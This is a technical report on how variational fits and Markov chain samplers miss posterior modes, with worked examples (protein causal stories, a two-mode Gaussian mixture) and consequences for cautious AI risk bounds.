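# Missed modes in approximate posterior samplers, and what they do to cautious risk bounds

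## Posteriors with several rival explanations

Bayesian inference starts with a set of candidate explanations of how the data arose and a probability for each, and revises the probabilities as data come in. Quite often, several explanations fit the data about equally well but disagree about things nobody has yet observed, so the result should include all of them. Computing this exactly is infeasible for most problems of interest, so statisticians and machine-learning researchers rely on approximate procedures. These often return some of the surviving explanations and leave out others, with no outward sign that any are missing.

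Missing an explanation matters most when that explanation predicts harm. Yoshua Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, proposes that an AI system refuse any action for which some plausible explanation of the data predicts serious harm. This rule bounds risk over all plausible theories, but it protects people only from harms predicted by explanations the system has found.

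### Two causal stories for the same measurements

A *theory* (or hypothesis, or explanation) is one complete candidate account of how the data arose. Its *prior* is the probability it has before the data come in, and its *likelihood* is the probability it gives to the data that did come in. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two and rescales:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / Z

Here H is a theory, D is the data, and Z is the sum of P(D | H) × P(H) over all theories, which makes the results add up to one. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of each theory given the data.

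A prior can give simpler theories more weight. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI system that explains the world without acting in it, with a prior that shrinks exponentially with the number of bits needed to write a theory down. If each extra bit halves the prior, a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1024 of the rival's weight, and it becomes more probable than the rival only if the data are more than 1024 times as likely under it.

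Suppose that biologists measure two proteins, A and B, in a hundred cells and find that the levels rise and fall together. Perhaps A activates B, or perhaps B activates A. The measurements can't distinguish these explanations because, as Li, Kanagawa and colleagues (2026) note in *Overcoming Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inference of Molecular Signalling Networks*, any joint density of two variables factorises both as p(A) p(B | A) and as p(B) p(A | B). For example, suppose that in the first explanation A is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and B equals 0.6 times A plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 0.64. The second explanation swaps A and B. Both produce the same joint distribution, a Gaussian with unit variances and correlation 0.6, so both give any dataset the same likelihood.

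The biologists will not know in advance that the coefficient is 0.6, so they have to average the likelihood over its possible values, which gives the *marginal likelihood* of each story. Geiger and Heckerman proved in 2002, in a theorem that Li and colleagues restate, that the two stories still tie if the priors on their coefficients are suitably matched. If the stories themselves also have equal priors, their posteriors will be equal however many cells the biologists measure.

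The tie holds only under certain conditions. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) warns that separately chosen coefficient priors can favour one direction merely because of how the model was written down. The data can also contain real evidence about direction, for instance if the noise is not Gaussian, because the two explanations may then no longer describe the same family of distributions.

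An experiment would distinguish the two explanations. If the biologists force A up to 2, the first predicts that B will average 1.2, and the second predicts that B will still average 0. Someone who considered only one explanation would be sure of the outcome but, on the available evidence, would have an even chance of being wrong.

With three variables, there can be more rival explanations. *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?* (Ghosh, Renooij and Kononova, 2026) gives the example of a chain in which X1 causes X2 and X2 causes X3. The reversed chain fits the data equally well, as does a fork in which X2 causes both X1 and X3. Each of the three graphs gets a third of the posterior, so the link from X1 to X2 has probability one third, even though it is real in this example. But when X1 and X3 separately cause X2, no other graph implies the same pattern of dependence, so enough data will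 identify the correct graph.

### A landscape visible one point at a time

A *mode* is a region of high posterior probability that a region of low probability cuts off from the others. The two protein stories are modes in this sense. The biologists have a third theory to consider, that the proteins have nothing to do with each other, and a correlation of 0.6 in a hundred cells all but rules it out. The large-sample formula that Ghosh and colleagues use puts each linked story ahead by a factor of roughly e^20, which leaves the unlinked theory about a billionth of the posterior. A search that adds or deletes one arrow at a time can get from one story to the other only by passing through that theory. (A search that may also reverse an arrow in a single move has no such trouble, so in a discrete space what counts as cut off depends partly on the steps available.)

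When theories vary continuously, the density alone can be enough to separate rival explanations. *MCMC Methods for Multi-modal Distributions* (Łatuszyński, Moores and Stumpf-Fétizon, 2025) assigns each point to the peak, or mode, reached by always following the slope uphill. The points that lead to the same mode form its basin of attraction. Even ordinary statistical models can have many modes. *Pathfinder* (2021) estimated that a logistic regression on a standard test dataset had hundreds with non-negligible mass.

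A much smaller case is enough to show most of what can go wrong. Let a theory be a single number x, and let the posterior density be

p(x) = 0.9 N(0,1) + 0.1 N(10,1)

where N(m,1) stands for a bell curve centred on m with variance 1. Call this the *two-mode example*. Nine tenths of the probability sits near 0 and one tenth near 10. Between them, at about x = 5.2, the density drops to some 400,000 times below the main peak and 46,000 times below the smaller one. The mean is 1 and the variance is 10.

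A *sampler* is any procedure that returns draws meant to follow the posterior. A sampler that has found only the bell curve at 0 will give a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and will put the chance that x exceeds 8 below one in a quadrillion, when the true figure is 9.8%. If harm occurs only above 8, that sampler makes an unsafe action look safe.

We can plot this curve and see both humps, but real problems do not allow this. *Exact Global MCMC with Denoising Diffusion* (Hill, 2026) describes the usual situation, in which a researcher can compute the *unnormalised density*, the product of prior and likelihood, for any one theory but cannot compute Z, which depends on all theories at once. Causal graphs quickly become too numerous to enumerate as variables are added. There are 25 graphs without loops on three variables, 29,281 on five, and more than 4 × 10^18 on ten. *Challenges and Considerations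 in the Evaluation of Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2024) puts the limit of exact calculation at about six variables.

Without the normalizing constant Z, a theory with an unnormalized density of 10^-40 might hold nearly all of the posterior or almost none of it, depending on the densities of the other theories. Researchers can still establish that one theory is a thousand times as probable as another, because Z cancels in the ratio. But that ratio gives no information about regions where nobody has evaluated the density.

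Even after finding every mode, a sampler must weight them by probability mass rather than height. Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020) point out in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations* that computing these relative weights requires an integral over each mode, which is hard even when all the modes have been located. In 16 dimensions, a Gaussian peak one tenth as high as its neighbour but 1.5 times as wide in every direction holds about 66 times as much probability.

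Researchers use three main families of approximation. *Variational fitting*, which *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) describes as turning inference into an optimisation problem, searches a family of simple densities for the one closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the reverse KL divergence, which can be low even when the fitted density misses modes. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) moves through the space of theories by random steps, accepting or rejecting each by a rule that needs only density ratios. After a long enough run, the share of time it spends in each region matches the posterior, but when modes are separated, the run needed can be impractically long. *Trained samplers* replace the long simulation with a neural network that learns to produce draws directly. They suit users who need fast draws from many related targets, the setting described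 in *Flow Sampling* (2026).

### Measuring what a sampler misses

To say how much a sampler has missed, number the modes and write p_j for the posterior probability of mode j and q_j for the share of the sampler's draws that land in it. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, defines the *missing mass* as

M = Σ_j max(p_j − q_j, 0)

which adds up the shortfalls and ignores the modes that the sampler visits too often. It has two parts. *Support loss* is the part from modes with q_j = 0, which the sampler never enters; these are missed modes in the strict sense. *Weight misallocation* is the part from modes that the sampler does enter, but too rarely. *Coverage* is the posterior mass of all the modes that the sampler reaches, so it equals one minus the support loss. (Statisticians also use the word for how often a confidence interval contains the true value, which is a different thing.)

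Take three modes and two samplers:

| | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Support loss | Misallocation | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior p | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | | | |
| Sampler S | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sampler T | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

M is 0.3 for both samplers. Because the p_j and the q_j each add up to one, the total shortfall equals the total excess, so M is the largest error a sampler can make in the probability of any statement that depends only on which mode is right. Here that statement is "mode 1 is right", to which both samplers give probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. The samplers still differ in practice, because twenty draws from T will include mode 3 about once on average, while S will never produce it.

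That difference also determines whether the error can be repaired. Draws that cover every mode can be reweighted, and Hill reports recovering correct mode weights from training data with badly wrong proportions. But Hill considers it a strict limit of learned samplers that they cannot reach regions missing from the training data.

Both kinds of loss occur in practice, even within one design. Xu trained one type of neural sampler twice on a synthetic density with 32 modes and exactly computable weights. One version put all its draws into a single mode and had a missing mass of 0.569, all of it support loss. The other reached all 32 modes but got the proportions wrong, and had a missing mass of 0.559, all of it misallocation. The two versions differed only in a setting that caps gradient size, but Xu did not vary that setting systematically and does not claim it as the general cause.

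The border between the two parts is less sharp in practice than in theory, because nobody observes q_j directly and people can only count draws. If the sampler would enter a mode once in a billion draws, its q_j is above zero, but after a million draws it will almost certainly look the same as a mode whose q_j is zero. In the two-mode example, a sampler that draws from N(0,1) lands beyond the valley roughly once in ten million draws, but it would be pedantic to say that it had found the mode at 10.

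### Errors that look like a missed mode

The most important problem to set aside is *misspecification*, where the posterior is itself wrong because the true theory had no prior weight. In an example from Yao and colleagues, two thirds of the data come from a bell curve centred on 5 and one third from a bell curve centred on −5, but the analyst's model allows only one bell curve. The exact posterior for its centre is concentrated near 5/3, where there are almost no data. Sampling did not cause this error, since the posterior has a known formula and only one mode.

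Ghosh and colleagues show the same thing with causal graphs. They generated data from five-variable systems in which a hidden common cause linked two variables, and they scored every possible graph, so the results involved no approximation. None of the graphs allowed for a hidden cause. In the structures most prone to quiet failure, the average posterior probability of a false direct link rose from 0.02 without the hidden cause to between 0.83 and 0.89 with it. More data made the error worse, because the correlation needed to bring in the false link is about √(ln N / N) for N observations, which falls from 0.21 at 100 observations to 0.04 at 5,000.

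A perfect sampler would eliminate missed modes but leave a misspecified posterior just as wrong. In the two-mode example, if the truth is x = 10, a sampler stuck near 0 has missed it, but if the truth is x = 25, the posterior itself gives it negligible probability. Bengio addresses misspecification by assuming that theories can be computer programs of any length, so that the set should contain a correct explanation, or at least the best one a human could conceive. That is a reasonable idealisation, but Bengio and colleagues concede that the choice of language for describing theories matters, and that it is still an open question whether the Bayesian formalism is neutral enough about theories.

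Yao and colleagues go further and treat several modes as a sign that no single setting of the model produced the data. This seems a fair inference for large datasets and models whose settings make different predictions, but it doesn't hold in general. Even if one of the two protein explanations is exactly right, the posterior will still have two modes.

A sampler can also find every mode in the right proportions but draw each of them too narrowly. In the two-mode example, a sampler that returns 0.9 N(0, 0.25) + 0.1 N(10, 0.25) halves the width of each hump. The missing mass is effectively zero, yet the sampler puts only 0.006% of each hump more than two units from its centre, compared with 4.6% in the true posterior. This error can be serious for rare outcomes, but it occurs around theories that the sampler has already found. Bengio lists it separately, as locally inaccurate probabilities,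 and thinks that further training can reduce it and that training errors can be used to measure what remains. He also lists spurious modes, which are false theories sampled as if they were plausible, and worries less about them because they mostly make a cautious system overly cautious.

Finally, some modes are copies of one another. *Folded Transport MCMC* (2026) explains that when a mixture of m bell curves treats them all identically, renumbering the curves leaves the posterior density unchanged. The posterior then has m! equivalent modes, or 3,628,800 for ten components. Neural networks have the same redundancy, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections doesn't change the output. In *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026), the expected number of moves between such copies stayed below one for every chain.

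By the formula above, a sampler confined to one of the six copies of a three-component mixture has a missing mass of 5/6, even though it has lost nothing. *A fast non-reversible sampler for Bayesian mixture models* (2025) notes that the copies may not matter when the question does not depend on the labels. So anyone computing missing mass should merge the copies before applying the formula.

Merging needs care because two different theories can make the same predictions about everything observed so far. Yao and colleagues advise that there is no need to capture all modes that are "predictively identical", which is sound when the aim is to predict more data of the same kind. The two protein theories are predictively identical for further measurements of undisturbed cells, but they predict different results when somebody forces A up, and merging them would discard that difference. For a decision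 about whether to act, two theories should be merged only if they predict the same consequences of the action.

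## Why minimising reverse KL divergence drops modes

Variational fitting approximates the posterior p with a simple density q. Whether q keeps a minor mode of p depends largely on how the analyst measures the closeness of q to p. The usual measure, reverse KL divergence, penalises q very little for missing a mode.

### Two averages of one log ratio

That measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two densities. The average can run over the draws of either density, so there are two versions:

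reverse KL: KL(q||p) = E_q[ln q(x) − ln p(x)]

forward KL: KL(p||q) = E_p[ln p(x) − ln q(x)]

E_q means the average over draws from q, and E_p the average over draws from p. Each version of the divergence is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in *nats*, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Reverse KL is an average over draws from q, so it becomes large when q often produces draws where the posterior density is tiny, but a region where q has no mass adds nothing to it. Forward KL becomes large when posterior mass lies where q is tiny, and it is infinite if q gives zero probability to a region that holds some of the posterior mass. People therefore call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering.

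Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, calls reverse KL the exclusive divergence and forward KL the inclusive one. He used them to compare two ways of approximating a large network of linked variables: mean-field methods, which treat the variables as independent, and belief propagation, in which neighbouring variables exchange local probability summaries. He argues that the two methods differ only in which divergence they minimise, not in how much of the network's structure they model. Knowing the divergence also helps predict the kind of solution a method will give, such as one that breaks a symmetry. For example, the two protein stories each have half the posterior, and a reverse-KL fit that can represent only one will settle on one of them, although the data favour neither.

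For a posterior, forward KL has an obvious drawback, since its average runs over draws from p, which are exactly what the analyst lacks. Reverse KL needs only draws from q, which are cheap, and the density of p at each of them. Even the unknown constant Z drops out. Writing the posterior as P(D | H) P(H) / Z and rearranging gives

E_q[ln (P(D | H) P(H)) − ln q(H)] = ln Z − KL(q||p)

The left-hand side is the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO). Statisticians call Z the evidence, and the ELBO can never exceed ln Z because KL(q||p) is never negative. Since Z is the same for every q, any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers reverse KL by the same amount. The optimisation therefore doesn't require knowing Z, as Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié (2026) note in *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse*. The analyst can compute the ELBO but not how far it is below ln Z, so the ELBO is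 a poor check for missing modes.

### What a lost mode costs

Suppose that q matches the posterior perfectly inside the modes it keeps, and that the modes it leaves out have total mass m. The kept modes hold 1 − m of the posterior, so q(x) = p(x) / (1 − m) wherever q puts any draws. The log ratio is then the same number at every draw, and so is its average:

KL(q||p) = −ln(1 − m)

A lemma in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* (Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz, 2025) implies that any density confined to the kept modes has a reverse KL divergence from the posterior of at least −log(1 − m), where m is the posterior mass of the missing modes. For small m, this minimum is roughly m. It is 0.01 nats when 1% of the posterior mass is missing, 0.105 when 10% is missing, and 0.69 when half is missing. It does not depend on how far away the missing modes are or on what they predict.

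Small errors in shape can raise reverse KL as much as missing a mode does. If q is a bell curve whose standard deviation is 10% too small in one direction, reverse KL rises by 0.0104 nats, slightly more than the increase from missing a mode with 1% of the posterior. In a problem with a hundred coordinates, the same error in every direction adds about one nat, as much as missing nearly two thirds of the posterior. An optimiser can therefore often reduce reverse KL more by correcting the shape of the main mode than by finding another.

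Samplers S and T from the earlier table both have a missing mass of 0.3, but S never enters mode 3, while T enters it too rarely. If a sampler draws perfectly within each mode, its reverse KL is Σ_j q_j ln(q_j / p_j), which is 0.29 for S and 0.20 for T. Forward KL is infinite for S, because S misses part of the support, and 0.25 for T.

### The two-mode example, fitted with one bell curve

Now return to the two-mode example and let the family consist of all single bell curves. Two of its members are of special interest:

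| Fit | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| N(0,1), on the main mode only | 0.105 | 4.67 |
| N(1,10), broad, over both modes | 2.61 | 0.83 |

The narrow fit misses a tenth of the posterior mass, which adds −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 to its reverse KL. Its reverse KL is still about 25 times smaller than the broad fit's, although its forward KL is more than five times larger.

The broad fit has the same mean and variance as the posterior, so it has the lowest forward KL of any Gaussian. But about 23% of its draws fall in the valley between 3 and 7, where the posterior has 0.13% of its mass, and these draws account for much of its reverse KL. The broad fit also estimates rare harm poorly. If harm occurs only above 8, the broad fit puts its probability at 1.3%, which is far better than the narrow fit's near-zero figure but still too low by a factor of seven.

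A third bell curve, N(10,1), sits on the minor mode and has a reverse KL of −ln 0.1, or 2.30. It is a *local minimum*, meaning that every small change makes it worse. As long as the fit stays clear of the main mode, giving it centre c and variance v changes its reverse KL to

2.30 + (c − 10)²/2 + (v − 1 − ln v)/2

which is lowest at c = 10 and v = 1. To reach the better fit at 0, the curve would have to go uphill first. If its width stays at 1, reverse KL climbs to about 9.7 as the centre passes 5.3. If the curve may widen on the way, the lowest pass is still about 4.4. Gradient descent with small steps only goes downhill, so a fit that starts near 10 stays there, with nine tenths of the posterior missing. Reverse KL nevertheless ranks this fit ahead of the broad one, which covers both modes.

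### Families too simple to hold both modes

A bell curve has only one hump, so some loss was unavoidable in that example. Much richer families have the same problem. *Mean-field* variational inference lets each coordinate of a theory follow any one-dimensional density, with any number of humps, but treats the coordinates as independent.

The protein stories show why assuming independence limits a mean-field fit. A theory here has two yes-or-no coordinates, whether A activates B and whether B activates A, so the two stories are (yes, no) and (no, yes). A mean-field fit that gives each coordinate even odds puts a quarter of its draws on each of the four combinations. These include (no, no), which the data almost rule out, and (yes, yes), a loop, which the set of candidate graphs does not allow. Draws on a theory with zero posterior probability make reverse KL infinite. The best a mean-field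 fit can do is settle on one story, with a reverse KL of 0.69 nats.

Sheng and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call two components of a posterior *ε-separated* if there are two coordinates, with a threshold on each, such that one component has at least 1 − ε of its mass below both thresholds and the other has at least 1 − ε above both. (The sign of either coordinate may be flipped first, which is what the protein case needs.) If ε is zero, a fit that puts mass in both corners must also put some in a mixed corner, where the posterior has none, so the best mean-field fit lies entirely in one component. For larger ε, they bound the share of the best fit that can lie in the less favoured corner:

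share ≤ (1 − t − √(1 − 2t)) / 2, where t = b / ln(1/ε)

Here b is ln 2 plus the lowest reverse KL a mean-field fit can reach. The bound applies when t is at most 1/2. It never exceeds 1/4, and it goes to zero as ε does, as long as b stays bounded.

To gauge the size of the bound, suppose the target is two equally weighted bell curves of variance 1, centred on (−a, −a) and (a, a). Fitting only one of them gives a reverse KL divergence of at most ln 2, so b is at most 1.39. The less favoured corner can then hold at most 11% of the fit at a = 2 and 1.8% at a = 3, although it holds nearly half of the target's mass. At a = 1 the curves overlap too much for the theorem to apply. In numerical fits by Sheng and colleagues, the fit clearly collapsed onto one mode at a = 3, and the starting point determined which mode survived.

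The theorem is about the exact minimum, so neither a better optimiser nor more restarts can avoid its conclusion. Whether it applies depends on how the modes are placed. Two modes that differ in only one coordinate do not meet the definition, and a mean-field fit can cover both. The two-mode example has just one coordinate, so a mean-field fit could reproduce it exactly.

A mean-field fit can drop either component, depending on the posterior weights and how well mean-field densities can fit each component. Let a_0 and a_1 be the lowest reverse KL that a mean-field fit can reach against components 0 and 1 separately, and let w be the posterior weight of component 0. If the components are exactly separated, the best fit lies in component 0 when w is above 1 / (1 + exp(a_1 − a_0)) and in component 1 when w is below it. If mean-field densities fit both components equally well, the threshold is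 one half, so a shift in w from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the whole fit from component 1 to component 0. The best fit can also lie in the less probable component. If component 0 has 60% of the posterior but a shape that is harder to fit, with a_0 = 0.5 and a_1 = 0, the threshold is 0.62 and the best fit lies in component 1, which has 40%.

Sheng and colleagues let the algorithm also rotate the coordinates. After a 45-degree turn, two bell curves on a diagonal become two humps along one axis and a single hump along the other, which a mean-field fit can reproduce. They tested this on mixture-model posteriors for two datasets, 1,000 simulated observations and 272 eruption times of the Old Faithful geyser. Each posterior has two equally probable modes, so each mode should get half of the draws. Over five runs, the average fraction of draws in the mode that received fewer was 0.000 on both datasets for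 plain mean-field fits, and 0.267 and 0.302, respectively, for the rotated fits.

That is a real improvement, but on average a fifth or more of the posterior mass was still in the wrong mode. The two modes in these tests were also label-swapped copies of each other, so the plain fits had lost nothing that affects predictions. The tests show that a rotated fit can hold two modes, and it would be good to see the method tried on rival explanations that make different predictions. The paper gives a collapse theorem for posteriors with more than two modes but leaves the remedy to future work.

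### Training that collapses although the family is rich enough

Choosing a family that contains the posterior does not guarantee that the fit keeps every mode. The minimum of reverse KL is then q = p, but an optimiser can stop elsewhere, as the N(10,1) fit showed.

Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024), in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, studied this in a deliberately easy setting. Their target is a mixture of two bell curves in d dimensions, each with variance 1 in every direction, centred on opposite sides of the origin at distance R. The fit is also a mixture of two such curves, so it can match the target exactly. They found that three numbers fully describe how the fitted centres move under *gradient flow* (gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps): how well each centre aligns with the target direction, and how well the two align with each other.

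Soletskyi and colleagues first simplified the problem further by giving the fit the correct weights and the correct distance from the origin, so that it had to learn only the directions of the two centres. Each centre is attracted towards one of the target's modes, and the two fitted curves repel each other. The repulsion should send the centres to different modes, but it fades exponentially with R² once the curves are apart. When R is large, each centre simply moves towards the side it starts on. If both start on the same side, both end up at the same mode, a mechanism they call *mean alignment*. This outcome is unstable below a critical distance R_c, so training escapes from it, but it is stable above R_c.

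At large R there is also a stable outcome in which the curves find different modes but with their weights swapped. The paper does not count this as collapse, but in this report's terms it is weight misallocation. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, a third of the posterior mass is in the wrong place, yet the reverse KL is only 0.23.

In many dimensions, a random start is nearly perpendicular to the target direction, with an alignment of about 1/√d. The two centres have a reasonable chance of moving in opposite directions only if d is at most of order R⁴. Up to that dimension, restarting with a new random seed is a practical fix.

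When the weights are trainable too, collapse happens differently. Early in training, both centres drift towards the same mode. Once one has settled there, the weight of the other curve starts to fall. The gradient on a centre is proportional to its weight, so that curve also slows down. Soletskyi and colleagues call this *vanishing weight*. In runs with ten dimensions and target weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the weak curve recovered quickly at R = 1, after a long delay at R = 1.9, and not at all at R = 2.5.

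For widely separated modes, they estimate that the delay grows like e^(R²). Going from R = 1.9 to R = 2.5 multiplies e^(R²) by 14, and at R = 5, the spacing in the two-mode example, it is about 72 billion. The formula implies a slow recovery at any distance, while the runs above R_c settled for good, so the two are in some tension. They say the finite steps of real training, which the calculation leaves out, can matter. For an analyst waiting for a fit to finish, the delay at R = 5 is in practice the same as no recovery.

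Implementation details can also affect whether a mode is dropped. The weights have to add up to one, and when the authors enforced this by rescaling them after each step, one weight went to zero more readily, particularly when the modes were close together.

To test whether this happens only when fitting two bell curves with two bell curves, Soletskyi and colleagues repeated the experiment with *normalizing flows*, neural networks that reshape a simple density into a complicated one whose value can still be computed. In two dimensions, a flow kept both modes at R = 2.5 and lost one at R = 3.1. They also searched for the critical distance in up to 128 dimensions, with ten random seeds for each experiment. They counted a run as collapsed if one mode ended up with less than 1% of the weight or if both centres pointed the same way. The critical distance was also finite for the flows, somewhat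 smaller than for the bell-curve mixtures, and it decreased as the dimension grew.

The flow did better when it started from a pair of bell curves placed in a random direction, with some seeds avoiding collapse at every distance tried. This agrees with the theory about restarts, but the starting pair already had the right number of curves, in the right proportions and at the right distance from the origin, which is information an analyst rarely has.

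Starting with a density wide enough to cover both modes does not always prevent mode collapse. Fogliani and colleagues tested this in 512 dimensions at R = 3, with target weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and trainable widths. Both fitted curves still moved to the same mode, and their variances quickly shrank to 1. A form of annealing that flattens the target at first and gradually restores it prevented the collapse in the same setting.

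These experiments use two bell-shaped modes and fairly small networks, so the numerical thresholds will not carry over to other problems. But the mechanism looks general, because it requires only that the training signal come from q's own draws, as it does for many neural samplers.

### Replacements, and where their posterior draws would come from

Forward KL is the obvious candidate to replace reverse KL, since losing a mode makes it very large or infinite. But minimising it requires draws from the posterior, and if these come from another sampler, the fit can be no more complete than that sampler. Suppose a Markov chain on the two-mode example has visited only the region around 0. Fitting a bell curve to its draws by forward KL gives N(0,1), which misses the other mode, yet the divergence estimated from those draws is practically zero.

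Exact posterior draws are easy to get for simulated datasets. In *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025) compared ways of training a single network that takes any dataset as input and returns an approximate posterior for it. For the forward-KL version, they draw a theory from the prior, simulate a dataset from that theory, and train the network to give the theory a high probability when it is shown the dataset. Because the theory and dataset come from the joint distribution, the theory is an exact draw from the posterior for that dataset. Repeating this many times minimises forward KL on average over simulated datasets, without sampling any posterior directly.

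The method's coverage is limited because it comes from the prior. Suppose a theory has a prior probability of one in a billion, but the actual data raise its posterior probability to 10%. The simulator will draw it about once in a billion samples, so the network's training data will probably never include it. If the prior halves with every extra bit of a theory's length, any theory thirty bits longer than the shortest ones has the same problem. The method also requires a model that can generate realistic data, and the network receives no real data until it is used.

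Another proposal is to use a divergence between the two KLs. The *α-divergence* is

(1 − E_q[(p/q)^α]) / (α(1 − α))

which approaches reverse KL as α goes to 0 and forward KL as α goes to 1. For a fit that is perfect except for lost modes of mass m, it equals (1 − (1 − m)^α) / (α(1 − α)). Losing 1% of the posterior then costs 0.02 at α = 0.5 and 0.10 at α = 0.9, compared with 0.01 under reverse KL. On paper, therefore, raising α makes lost modes more expensive.

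The formula also averages over q's own draws, which contain no information about a mode that q never samples. For the N(0,1) fit to the two-mode example, the ratio p/q is 0.9 at practically every draw. An analyst who knows p only up to the constant Z cannot tell 0.9 from 1, and so cannot observe the shortfall that the divergence penalises. Sheng and colleagues leave open whether some value of α would make mean-field fits keep several modes. Even if one did, this would be true of the exact minimum, and training would still have to find it.

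Mixture families are the third common suggestion. They remove the limit on mean-field fits, because a mixture can put mass in two corners and nowhere else. But the fits that collapsed in the gradient flow experiments were themselves mixtures. Adding components makes it more likely that one starts close enough to reach a minor mode, but it doesn't help with a mode that none of them starts near.

### When reverse KL is the better choice

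Mittal and colleagues found that forward KL did better than reverse KL in one kind of problem, a small posterior with several modes. Their example was inferring the centres of a two-cluster mixture in five dimensions. With a transformer and a normalizing flow, the squared distance from MCMC draws was 1.20 for forward KL and 3.00 for reverse KL, compared with 4.01 for draws from the prior. The forward-KL network returned the clusters in either order, as the true posterior does, whereas the reverse-KL network returned them in only one.

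In larger problems the ranking reversed. For a linear regression with a hundred inputs, the distance was 4.90 with reverse KL and 5.64 with forward KL. For predictions from a small neural network with a single input, the average loss was 0.39 with reverse KL and 16.11 with forward KL. The authors suspect that forward KL averages over modes. Two sets of network weights can each fit the data well while the point halfway between them fits badly, much as the broad bell curve puts draws in the valley between 0 and 10.

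Reverse KL also does better when the assumed model is wrong. It needs only a formula for the unnormalised density, so the network can train on real datasets whose generating process is unknown, whereas forward KL needs data simulated from the model. Mittal and colleagues assumed a neural-network regression model for data generated by a different random process. With the flow-based fit, the prediction loss was 8.56 for forward KL and 0.12 for reverse KL. Training the reverse-KL version on data like the test data reduced its loss to 0.055.

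Reverse KL is a sensible default if the posterior has one mode, if its modes are copies of one another, or if the aim is to predict more data of the same kind. The favourable results come largely from such cases. In the mixture problem, its average loss of 0.47 was as good as the 0.48 of a standard MCMC method, as one would expect if the missing mode is the same theory with its labels swapped. The comparison of distances also needs some caution because, as the authors acknowledge, MCMC draws are only an approximate reference.

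The protein stories are a harder test because they predict different results when the biologists force A up. If a reverse-KL fit kept only one of them, comparing prediction losses on undisturbed cells would not reveal the problem.

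## Why Markov chains rarely cross between separated modes

Unlike a variational method, a Markov chain does not have to fit the posterior with a simple density. But it needs a long run when the modes are separated, and for simple posteriors we can calculate how long.

### How a chain moves

The simplest chain is *random-walk Metropolis*. From its current point x, it draws a candidate y nearby and computes p(y)/p(x), in which the unknown constant Z cancels. If the ratio is at least one, the chain moves to y. Otherwise, it moves with probability equal to the ratio, and if it stays, x counts as another draw. In the two-mode example, a chain at 0 accepts a step to 0.5 with probability 0.88. A chain at 4 accepts a step to 4.5 with probability 0.12, but it always accepts a step back to 3.5.

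To see why this rule is correct, suppose the chain's position already follows the posterior. The rate of moves from x to y is p(x) times the chance of proposing y times the chance of accepting it, which equals the proposal probability times the smaller of p(x) and p(y). The rate from y to x is the same, so the moves cancel and the chain's position still follows the posterior. This equality of rates is called *detailed balance*. If the chain can also get from any region to any other, it will converge to the posterior from any start, but this argument puts no bound on how long that takes.

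*Langevin* chains use the slope of the density as well. With U = −ln p, they follow the equation

dθ = −U'(θ) dt + √2 dW

where W is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. The first term pushes θ towards higher density, and the second shakes it. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, notes that an equation of this form also satisfies detailed balance, and that its long-run density is proportional to e^(−U), which here is the posterior. A computer approximates it in small steps. With steps of 0.1 time units, a chain at θ = 3 is pulled back by 0.3 at each step, while the noise typically moves it by 0.45 in either direction. To reach the valley near 5.2, the noise has to win against a growing pull many times in a row.

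*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* gives the point a random momentum and lets it coast, which carries it much further within a mode. But coasting conserves energy, so the point gets over a barrier only if it starts with enough. In the two-mode example, only about one momentum draw in 400,000 supplies enough energy to leave the main mode. This is consistent with a theoretical result, cited by Yao and colleagues, that even an optimally tuned Hamiltonian sampler can mix as poorly as random-walk Metropolis on a density with two modes. Chen, Liu and Yang attribute the weakness of all these methods to their local moves in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with Diffusion Paths* (2026).

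Proposing bigger jumps works well in one dimension but rarely works in high dimensions. In one dimension, a jump drawn uniformly from an interval 24 units wide lands within two units of the minor mode one time in six. In ten dimensions, with a box that wide in every direction, the chance of landing within two units of the mode in every coordinate is one in 60 million. Almost all such jumps land where the posterior has almost no mass, and the chain rejects them.

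### Mixing time, spectral gap and bottlenecks

The *mixing time* measures how slowly a Markov chain converges to the posterior. It is the number of steps needed, from the worst starting point, to bring the distribution of the chain's position within a chosen distance of the posterior, such as 0.01. The usual measure of closeness is *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

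The *spectral gap* describes the slowest part of this convergence. Chen and colleagues define it as one minus the largest correlation that any numerical summary of a theory can have between its values at successive steps, once the chain has settled. The gap's inverse, the *relaxation time*, is roughly the number of steps over which the most persistent summary's correlation with its earlier values fades.

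The *conductance* Φ of a Markov chain measures its worst bottleneck. It is the smallest probability, over all sets S of theories holding at most half the posterior, that a chain distributed as the posterior within S leaves S at the next step. A chain that starts this way in the worst set leaves it within t steps with probability at most tΦ. By Cheeger's inequality, the spectral gap lies between Φ²/2 and 2Φ, so a small Φ guarantees slow convergence.

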